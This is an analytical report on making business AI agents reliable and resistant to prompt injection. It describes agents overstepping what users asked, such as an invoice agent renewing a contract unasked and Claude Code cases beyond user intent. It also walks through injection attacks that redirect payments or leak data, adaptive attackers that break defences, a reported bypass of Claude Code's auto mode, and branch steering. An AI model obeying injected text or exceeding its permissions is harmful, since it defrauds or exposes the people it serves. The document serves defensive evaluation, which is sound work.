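A company can test an agent thoroughly and then find that the supplier has replaced the model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while developing their questions but couldn't include it in the final test because Google had retired it. Google was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a company whose software still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one. Buyers of a finished product often have even less control over the model, as when Microsoft moved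 Copilot for Word to a newer one in July 2026.

Newer models are usually better overall, but not at every task. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 62.7% on the car insurance tasks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.6%. An insurer that upgraded just because the model was newer could have got more errors.

Even an update that raises average accuracy can let more errors through. Suppose a new version corrects 300 of the wholesaler's 500 monthly errors but introduces 200 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. But if the clerk had learned which invoices the old version got wrong and still checks only those, the clerk now misses 200 errors a month, having previously caught them all.

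Rabanser and colleagues recommend running the same tests again at regular intervals, partly because a company's own systems change too. The wholesaler would need to keep a few hundred old invoices with known correct answers, including the awkward ones, and run each several times before a new version handles real payments. It would have to pay for this testing every time the supplier releases a new version.

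### Whether consistency keeps up with ability

A model that was right every time would also be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider current models too far from perfect for it to matter. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

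Their measure of consistency also rewards an agent for always failing, however. For each task with a success rate of $p$, it is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

Replacing a model that fails every task on every run with one that completes each task half the time lowers the consistency score from 1 to 0, even though the new model is more capable. Flat scores over two years are therefore compatible with agents always completing a growing share of tasks. The overall reliability score also includes whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses a similar amount of computing each time. Auditors and budget holders may care about that, but an agent can do both and still get an invoice wrong.

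Results based on pass^k are more encouraging. Humanity's First Exam included several pairs of successive models:

| Earlier and newer model | Failures on a single try | Groups not right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.2%, then 12.9% | 55.3%, then 43.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 14.3%, then 6.6% | 50.3%, then 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2%, then 2.2% | 16.6%, then 7.6% |

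The failure rates for single tries and for consistency both fell by about a fifth for Gemini and by about half for Claude. For GPT, the consistency failure rate fell faster. The margins of error are several percentage points, but these results don't suggest that consistency is improving more slowly than single-try accuracy.

Other tests also show that consistency has improved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, the average score in the tests by Li and colleagues rose by 12 points, while the share of tasks completed 20 times out of 20 rose by 35 points. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* compares two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from about a third with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, success at issuing commands fell by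 about 10% by the fifth repeat, whereas in earlier work it fell by almost half by the fourth for some models.

Cheap models can still be much less consistent than the leading ones. In APIFlow-Bench, the leading models' scores fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to pass all five runs instead of one, while GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 26.3 points.

Consistency now seems to be improving at least as fast as accuracy on structured tasks with a clear right answer. The pessimistic finding carries more weight for open-ended work, because most of the encouraging results come from tasks with fixed tools or short answers.

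As random failures become rarer, repeated failures make up a larger share of the total. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four runs on 97.9% of the questions, and right all four times on 97.5%. When it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong in all four runs. The wholesaler's clerk could learn to expect such a model's mistakes, but running an invoice twice would hardly ever reveal one.

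## Training and filters against injection, and what they cost

To defend against prompt injection, a developer can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Software can also screen or rewrite that material before the model gets it, or check each action the agent proposes before it runs. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 41 published defences into similar groups, with 7 working on the model, 18 on the text and 16 on the agent's actions. They tested eight, and none was secure, useful and fast at once.

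### Training the model

Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses reinforcement learning to train its models to resist injection. It plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. The attacks have to keep changing, or the model may learn to resist only the ones used in training.

To make its models resist injection, OpenAI trains them alongside GPT-Red, a model that attacks them. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The attacker earns a reward for each successful injection, and the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. If they didn't have to finish the task, they could earn rewards by refusing everything.

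The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, had one-sixth as many failures on direct injections as an earlier model. But it did only slightly better than its predecessor on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Training a model to resist injection is the defence that burdens the buyer least, since it adds no delay or tokens to each task. But the buyer can't adjust the training, and it may change how the model handles documents that contain no injection.

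### Screening and rewriting text

A filter is usually a small model that checks text for injections before it reaches the main model. When it flags a passage, the software can block the document, delete the passage, or leave it in with a warning. Other methods put marks around outside text or paraphrase it, without trying to detect attacks, in the hope of making any attack less effective.

Some filters work much better than others. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each scenario. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards, which included filters, reduced this to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

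In tests by Wang and colleagues, methods such as marking and paraphrasing changed an agent's running time by 6% or less but gave little protection. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so a newer one might make better use of the marks.

### Checking actions: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), replaces most of these requests with automatic checks. A filter scans web pages, files and other tool results, and adds a warning to anything suspicious. A separate model then checks the agent's actions. Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, are exempt from this check because they do little harm or are easy to undo.

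Anthropic gives the checking model only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the web pages and files the agent reads, so an injection in them can't reach the checker directly. It also leaves out the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to persuade the checker. If an agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the checker can block the attempt without seeing what prompted it.

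However, the checker can't always determine where a detail came from. A similar checker at the wholesaler could confirm that the agent was supposed to pay a supplier, but not whether the account number came from the supplier's record or from the invoice.

The check has two stages to keep costs down. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a second, slower stage with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%.

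The slower check also let dangerous actions through more often. The share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action.

When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. So a false positive usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the job.

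Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the checker for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the checker more information, such as whether the agent was about to send code somewhere public or private, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure includes attacks Apollo had already shown to Anthropic, so the results on attacks Apollo had withheld are better evidence. On the withheld attacks, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate to expect in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

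Anthropic says the check uses a small number of extra tokens per command, and has stopped charging for them on most subscriptions. Other checkers add more overhead. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Task Shield, which has a language model compare each command with the user's request, made the agent take about three times as long.

False positives are harder to judge from the outside. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the checker is catching real problems. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

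### Honest text that goes missing

A model can avoid obeying a planted instruction by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. The attack fails either way, so both count the same in the attack success rate.

Legitimate business documents often contain sentences that sound like instructions. An invoice may tell the customer to deduct 2% for payment within ten days, or to quote a certain reference. If a defence against injection makes an agent skip such lines, the customer loses the discount, and nobody is likely to suspect the defence.

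*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, defines fidelity as keeping text that the task needs, even when the text looks like an instruction. It measures fidelity as the share of cases in which the model did not ignore the planted text, and security as the share in which the model did not obey it.

Ordinary utility scores don't detect this kind of damage. A test without instruction-like text gives the model nothing to drop, and if the test contains an attack unrelated to the task, the right answer is the same whether the model processed the attack as text or skipped it. A person may not notice the damage either. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note that accompanies the paper, points out that a translation with one sentence missing still reads fluently.

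Hermon and colleagues therefore planted text that the task needed. In one example, the model has to list every university in a document, and the planted text is a question about which state Stanford University is in. Software can tell whether the model obeys the question (it answers "California"), treats it as text (it adds Stanford to the list) or ignores it (it leaves Stanford out).

The researchers built 1,168 such cases, in which models had to translate, edit, list or count things. They ran them on 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, including these:

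| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

No combination scored high on both. Larger models were not reliably better, and more reasoning improved security but not fidelity.

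SecAlign is a form of training, while DefensiveTokens adds special tokens to the prompt. They look about equally secure on Llama 3.1 8B, but they differ in how often the model still processes the planted text correctly. Of the 574 cases in which the undefended model had obeyed that text, the model with SecAlign processed it correctly in 54% and dropped it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, the model processed it correctly in 27% and dropped it in 60%.

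Most of the planted questions were harmless, and answering one is less serious than leaking a file, so the low security scores in the table look worse than they are. When Hermon and colleagues ran 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never used a tool for the attacker, but their fidelity was only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively. Defences may not explain all of the low fidelity, since Llama 3.3 70B scored just 44.0% without any added defence.

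Retraining can reduce the loss of fidelity. The researchers retrained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of the retraining, the model ignored the planted text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it in less than 1%. This is encouraging, but the model has only 8 billion parameters and the attacks were fixed. Newer models have also replaced the strongest ones in the study and may do better.

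How much text a defence should drop depends on what each mistake costs. If $C_{fid}$ is the cost of losing an honest passage and $C_{sec}$ the cost of a hijack, dropping a passage is worthwhile when the probability that it is an attack exceeds

$$\tau = \frac{C_{fid}}{C_{fid} + C_{sec}}$$

If a lost line costs the wholesaler $50 and a hijacked payment costs $50,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the agent should ignore anything even slightly suspicious. For a translation agency that loses $500 over a missing sentence and $50 over a hijacked translation, the threshold is 91%. A single setting can't suit both, so a defence that a developer trains into a model for general sale will be wrong for some customers.

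### Robust or useful

GPT-Red attacks models to train them. Yin and colleagues built a similar attacker, PISmith, to test defences. PISmith learns by trial and error against one defence, and can only send text and read the replies.

PISmith was first tested on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained with SecAlign. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time on average. PISmith succeeded on 87% of single attempts, and within ten attempts in almost every case. It had trained on only 100 examples of one kind of task.

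They then added seven other defences to Qwen3-4B, one at a time. Some were filters, and others marked or cleaned the text. PISmith easily broke the defences that preserved the model's accuracy. The ones that resisted it better also blocked harmless material, and the model's accuracy fell severely when there was no attack.

Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. A more capable model can probably resist many attacks without such blunt defences. Yin and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The closest they tested was GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, which had some training against injection. On one set of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against it at most 2% of the time. PISmith succeeded on 24% of single attempts, and on 52% after training on more varied tasks.

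### Two defences against four

Companies often combine defences, on the theory that an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested this with 13 defences, alone and in combinations of up to four. Their agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and did banking, travel and office tasks. These are some of the results for a fixed set of attacks:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attempts that succeeded | TDR | Time per task | Tokens, relative to no defence |
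|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 15 seconds | 1.0 |
| Marks around outside text, fewer tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 23 seconds | 0.6 |
| Action check, text cleaning | 50.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 935 seconds | 3.0 |
| Stack of four | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11 seconds | 3.1 |

The four combined defenses marked outside text, cleaned it with two different tools and checked each action. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only two of its 40 ordinary tasks, so the short time per task is no advantage.

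TDR is the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent used any tool that can change something, such as one that sends messages or makes payments. It can include attacks that got only partway, which the attack success rate would miss. The pair had a TDR of 47.9%, compared with zero for the stack.

But TDR also counts changes the user asked for, so an agent told to pay a bill adds to its TDR by paying the right one. The stack scored zero mostly because the agent did so little, completing 7.1% of its tasks under attack.

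The stack's advantage also disappeared when Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each combination. The stack and the pair then each let through 8% of attacks, and TDR was 39% for the stack and 31% for the pair. The stack's two extra defences had lowered utility by 72.5 percentage points with no visible gain against tailored attacks.

The researchers attributed 30 of the stack's 38 failures to defences interfering with each other. In a similar conflict between two defences, one added marks to a file's number, and the agent couldn't open the file because no file had the altered number. The same could easily happen to an invoice number. One repair, which preserved the record of where each piece of text came from, raised the stack's utility from 5.0% to 35.0%, and the fixed attacks still failed. A company should therefore test its whole combination of defences on ordinary work, even if each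 one did well by itself.

The pair's small loss of utility may not carry over to stronger models either. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time with no defence. The pair cut this to zero but lowered utility by 15 points, a large loss for so small a gain in security. But the low rate mainly shows that the attacks were weak, since PromptArmor's attackers succeeded against that model about half the time.

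### A hundred false alarms

The wholesaler could avoid losing legitimate text by having a clerk check every invoice the filter flags. The cost of the clerk's time would then depend on the number of false alarms.

Suppose that one of the month's 10,000 invoices is hostile, and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. The clerk gets about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. If $r$ is the share of invoices that are hostile, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged invoice is hostile is

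$$P = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

Even when a filter catches 90% of hostile invoices, as few as 0.9% of its alarms can be correct. Its supplier could still truthfully call it 99% accurate if it classifies 99% of all invoices correctly.

The filter can still be worth its cost. If the clerk needs five minutes for each alarm and costs $40 an hour, the false alarms cost about $330 a month. Suppose the hostile invoice would divert $50,000 if it worked, and that it would work 5% of the time without the filter. Catching 90% of such invoices then saves $2,250 a month on average, far more than the false alarms cost. If the model is more resistant and the invoice would work only 0.1% of the time, the filter saves just $45 a month and costs more than it saves. Filters therefore become less valuable as models improve, because they prevent smaller losses while raising the same number of false alarms.

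The number of mistaken blocks also depends on what the filter checks. A false positive rate of 0.4% per action, like auto mode's, can produce more of them than a rate of 1% per invoice, because the wholesaler's agent takes 20 steps on each invoice. Checking every step would produce about 800 mistaken blocks a month, compared with about 40 if the filter checked only the payments.

### False confidence or a higher cost of attack

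Sander Schulhoff, who ran a prompt injection competition that collected over 600,000 attacks, thinks companies should not buy filters. He argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that sellers test filters on attacks that people wrote for other models, which makes the filters look far better than they are. He also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which attacks adapted to each defence beat most of the 12 tested. He thinks filters do not discourage attackers and make companies overconfident. He recommends ordinary security practices, such as restricting access to data, and thinks better of designs like CaMeL, which limit what an agent can do.

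He also argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is little help, because the number of possible prompts is so vast that the remaining 1% is vast too. This is his weakest point, because a filter's value depends on how long an attacker takes to find a prompt that works, and the number of possible prompts doesn't determine that. His evidence on whether filters discourage attackers comes from competitions, where people expect to face a filter and risk nothing by trying again. A fraudster who emails one company may get no reply and learn nothing from a failure. His criticism of how sellers test filters is much stronger, and PISmith's results support it.

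The usual reply is that a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks harder. Anthropic argues that auto mode's two checks reinforce each other, because an injection has to get past the filter and then make the agent propose an action that passes a second check, which doesn't receive the injected text.

In Anthropic's own coding test, safeguards meant the stronger attacker needed an average of five or six attempts to succeed against Claude Opus 5, instead of about one, but it still eventually succeeded in every scenario. The extra attempts could deter someone who risks discovery each time, but they are unlikely to deter a fraudster who sends emails in bulk.

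Overconfidence is also a danger. In late August, within two months of Cat Wu's confident remark about Anthropic's defences, Johann Rehberger published a way to bypass auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the samples were tiny, with three or four successes in five runs, so the percentage means little, though even one success shows that auto mode can fail.

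Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A filter may be a sensible way for the wholesaler to reduce the number of successful attacks, but it is a poor reason to let the agent pay any account.

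## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do, and what that costs

Training and filters aim to stop attackers from hijacking a model. Other defences assume that attackers will sometimes succeed, and limit what a hijacked model can do. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker can't get round them by rewording an invoice. The main drawback is that the agent can also do less for the company.

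### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege means giving a program only the access and powers it needs for its task. The wholesaler's agent, for example, does not need to open personnel files or change the bank account in a supplier's record.

Letting an agent use an employee's login is quick to set up, but the agent can then open everything the employee can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security staff, recommends giving the agent its own identity, with credentials that cover one task and soon expire. It also recommends enforcing each limit close to what it protects. If the wholesaler wants the agent to get approval for payments over $5,000, the payment system should refuse any that lack it, because stating the limit in the agent's prompt isn't enough.

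The guide describes an invoice agent that detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. No attacker is involved here, but a rule that blocked this renewal would work equally well against one triggered by an injection. Least privilege therefore helps with both prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. For example, a $5,000 limit caps the loss from either fraud or a misread decimal point.

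Companies can also restrict the computer the agent runs on. In a sandbox, which is an isolated environment, the agent can reach only the files and programs the company has put there. Allowing outgoing connections only to a list of approved addresses makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send data out. The wholesaler's list could contain little more than the mail server, the accounting system and the bank. The agent could still email data to a stranger, so the mail server needs its own limit on recipients. An agent that researches new suppliers is harder to restrict this way, because it has to visit websites that nobody has listed.

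These limits take work, because someone has to decide which permissions each task needs and review them when the software changes. OpenAI warns that a connection that can only read today may be able to write after an update. The Frontier Model Forum considers granting permissions only when a task needs them, and revoking them straight afterwards, an open research problem. It notes that such temporary permissions make agents less convenient for recurring tasks, which are one of their main attractions. If the limits are too tight, employees who find the approved agent awkward may switch to one that the company doesn't control.

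Even perfect least privilege leaves the agent with the permissions its job requires. The wholesaler's agent has to be able to pay suppliers, and a fraudster wants to exploit that permission.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for dangerous combinations of powers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

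- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but widens the third property to include changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers fraudulent payments.

Meta gives examples of how to restrict different agents. A travel assistant reads the web and holds its user's details, so the user has to confirm every booking. A research assistant reads the web and can send requests anywhere, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from approved authors. An agent can also switch from one combination of permissions to another, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently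 losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

The wholesaler's agent breaks the rule because it reads strangers' invoices, sees bank details and schedules payments. It needs the invoices to do its job and the company's records to check them. The wholesaler could have someone else make the payments or split the agent in two. One agent would read the invoice and fill in a form, and the other would check the form against the records and pay. That works only if the form can't carry an attacker's instructions to the second agent, so it should accept little more than numbers and names from a fixed list.

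The rule's main merit is that a manager can apply it without understanding how models work, but it is crude. Meta says it targets the most serious consequences and doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or false information in an agent's answer. For an employer whose model scores CVs, a false answer is the main danger. Meta also concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive. This is a large limitation, because most of the business agents that Pan and colleagues examined in interviews could run that way.

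### Plans made before the agent reads anything

An agent that has to combine all three properties can still be fairly safe if it decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss. The assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address, and ordinary software stops it from doing anything else. An injection in the calendar can't add a step or change the address, though it can still change what the email says.

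Willison proposed a stricter design in 2023, in which a model without tools reads any untrusted text and a second model, which never sees that text, uses the tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to send all of this month's invoice files to the accounts department. One malicious file could cause an ordinary agent to email other files to an attacker. In the version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend, a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, so the most a malicious file can do is get itself misclassified as one.

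### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich took this idea further with CaMeL, published in 2025. Suppose a clerk asks the wholesaler's agent to pay the invoice for order 4417 if the invoice is no more than the order amount.

In the first step, a model with access to the clerk's request and a list of tools, but not to the invoice, writes a program. In simplified form, it might look like this:

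```
order   = find_order(4417)
account = find_supplier(order.supplier).account
invoice = find_invoice(4417)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due?", invoice)
if amount <= order.amount:
    schedule_payment(account, amount)
```

Next, an ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. At the fourth line, it passes the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.

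While the program runs, the interpreter records where each value came from. The account number came from the wholesaler's supplier records, and the amount came from the invoice. Before each action, the interpreter checks these origins against a policy. The wholesaler's policy might allow the agent to pay only into accounts whose numbers come from the supplier records.

Suppose the invoice contains an injected instruction to pay into a different account. The first model never receives this text. The text may mislead the second model, but that model can't make payments, and the program has already fixed where the account number comes from. If the first model had instead written a program that took the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would have traced the number to the invoice and blocked the payment.

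The record of origins also prevents some leaks that a fixed plan alone would allow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives the example of a plan to draft a reply and send it. An injection gets the second model to quote private notes in the draft, which the next step then sends. If the record shows that part of the draft came from the notes, the interpreter can block the reply.

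CaMeL doesn't protect the wholesaler from false figures. A supplier who delivers half an order and bills for all of it will be paid in full, because the program above never checks the delivery note. A supplier who bills $10,900 for a $10,000 order will fail, but only because the program compares the two amounts, which ordinary accounting software could also do.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, give a formula for what such designs should guarantee, which in simplified form is

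$$a = f(T, g(U))$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $T$ is the trusted content and $U$ is the untrusted content. The function $g$ determines what information the agent takes from the untrusted content, and $f$ determines how it uses that information. The system fixes both functions before it reads $U$. An attacker who controls $U$ can't change $f$ or $g$, but can change the value of $g(U)$. In the wholesaler's case, that value is the amount.

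The attacker may also be able to choose between actions that the program allows. If the program pays urgent invoices at once and sends the rest to a clerk, a fraudster will mark the invoice as urgent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It can also leak data. For example, a program might send a stranger one of two standard replies, and an injection might make the choice depend on a private fact. The stranger then learns the fact from which reply arrives, although the reply itself contains nothing private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that recording the origin of each value doesn't prevent this unless the system also records what determined the choice.

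### Why the figures for CaMeL disagree

Few dispute that CaMeL stops most injections, but estimates of how much it reduces utility vary widely. Debenedetti and colleagues reported only a modest loss. Other researchers later tested it and found that it cut utility by more than half.

Two of these tests used AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 publicly downloadable models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. In the table, utility is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack columns give the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded.

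| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks, GPT-4o-mini | Utility, 15 open models | Attacks, 15 open models | Tokens per task, 15 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28.0k |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63.4k |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28.1k |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93.7k |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
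| CapLite | not tested | not tested | 28.1% | 0.0% | 17.1k |

CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks on the open models, and 17 of those 20 were on a single model. But it depends on the model writing a working program, and small models are often bad at this. For 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a program the interpreter could run, and the figure was 68% for Granite-4.2-8B. CaMeL has the model repair a faulty program up to ten times, which helps explain why it used more than three times as many tokens as an agent with no defence.

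The loss can be much smaller with a model that writes programs well. Gemma-4-12B failed to produce a working program in only 3.3% of runs, and under attack it completed 55.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 63.4% without. Larger models don't always lose less. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 47.5% of its tasks under attack with CaMeL and 77.9% without, and Xu and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and how often its programs failed.

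Xu and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers designed and tested it mainly with large commercial models. The modest loss its developers reported and the large loss others measured could therefore both be right. Both later tests also come from researchers who were presenting a rival design and had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Neither test used a leading model of late 2026, so a company that uses one shouldn't assume that CaMeL would halve its agent's utility.

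The loss in performance also depends on the kind of tool the agent uses. Choudhary and colleagues tested a version of CaMeL that operates websites by clicking and typing, on 400 tasks with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It completed 13.2% of the tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary agent. An older model, GPT-5, wrote the programs, which may account for part of the gap. But the basic difficulty is that the program has to be written before the agent opens any pages, and it has to cover every page the agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which introduced this version, reports that it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that researchers had so far applied fixed programs only in simple settings with a few well-defined actions.

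Clicking also weakens the security guarantee, because a model has to look at the page to find the right button. In one test, Choudhary and colleagues planted content on a page where the program was supposed to upvote a post. In four of five runs, the agent clicked another post's downvote button instead. The attack made the model locate the wrong button without changing the program.

The paper's own design, Secure-CUA, hides the untrusted parts of the page and writes a new short program for each step. It completed 53.6% of the tasks, almost as many as the ordinary agent, but took about three times as long. It also needs someone to write rules that identify the untrusted parts of each website. The main test included no attacks, so the argument that Secure-CUA is secure depends on its design and on the accuracy of those rules.

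This gives the wholesaler another reason to connect its agent directly to the accounting software. Looking up an order is a command with a known result, so the model can include it in a program without first seeing the screen.

Whether CaMeL uses more tokens than an ordinary agent depends on the setting. In the website tests, it used about half as many because it planned once instead of re-examining the page at every step, but it took nearly three times as long.

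A defense with low overhead can still greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an overhead below 30% on most queries for IsolateGPT, which isolates the applications connected to a model from each other. When Wen and colleagues tested IsolateGPT on AgentDojo, it stopped every attack but completed only 6.25% of the tasks.

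Unfinished tasks are likely to cost a business more than extra tokens. If the token counts for the open models applied to the wholesaler's 10,000 invoices, CaMeL would use about 660 million extra tokens a month, which would cost $660 at an invented price of $1 per million. If CaMeL left 500 more invoices unfinished, and a clerk paid $40 an hour needed five minutes to finish each one, the clerk's time would cost about $1,670.

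### Stricter and looser alternatives

In CapLite, ordinary software derives the security rules from the tool descriptions, and the model writes none of them. A planning model, which receives only the user's request, commits to a list of actions that change something. Before each of these actions, the software checks that details such as the recipient and amount exactly match values in the user's request. If a detail appears only in a document, CapLite asks the user to confirm it, whereas CaMeL's policy may still allow it.

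None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded, and it used fewer tokens than an agent with no defence. However, its utility was only 28.1%. Small models often left a necessary action out of the plan, and a CapLite plan can't repeat a step for each record or choose between steps based on what the agent finds. The rule about details would also be a serious problem for the wholesaler, because a clerk who asks the agent to pay this month's invoices doesn't state the amounts. The agent would have to ask about each of the 10,000 payments.

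*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser system, which checks each command the agent sends to a tool against a list of rules, such as one that allows messages only to a named colleague. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks whether a change would let the agent do anything new. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect automatically. For the others, the company can have a person decide, or set the software to refuse or accept them all.

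Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The independent results in the table are worse, at 7.2% and 4.9%. Some of the difference is probably due to the quality of the rules, which depends on the model that writes them. In the tests on 15 open models, at least one attack succeeded with 14 of them. The rules were also often too strict, blocking between 25% and 77% of the changes agents tried to make under attack. People can write the rules instead, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that they make mistakes too. It also points out that Progent checks only commands to tools, so it doesn't protect the text of an agent's answer.

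*DRIFT* (2025) describes a design between CaMeL and Progent. One model plans which tools the agent will use and what details each command should contain. When the agent departs from the plan, another model decides whether to allow it. A third component deletes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT kept most of the model's utility and let through few attacks. No attacks succeeded with four of the 15 open models, but those four completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack, so this is weak evidence that DRIFT is secure.

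AgentSys did best in its own developers' tests on GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't fix the plan in advance. Before each tool use, the main agent specifies the form the answer must take, such as a name and an email address. A temporary agent then reads the tool's output and returns only those items. This keeps the main agent's prompt short, which may be why utility was slightly higher than with no defence. But an item can still contain an attacker's words, so AgentSys reduces the risk without offering a guarantee like CaMeL's.

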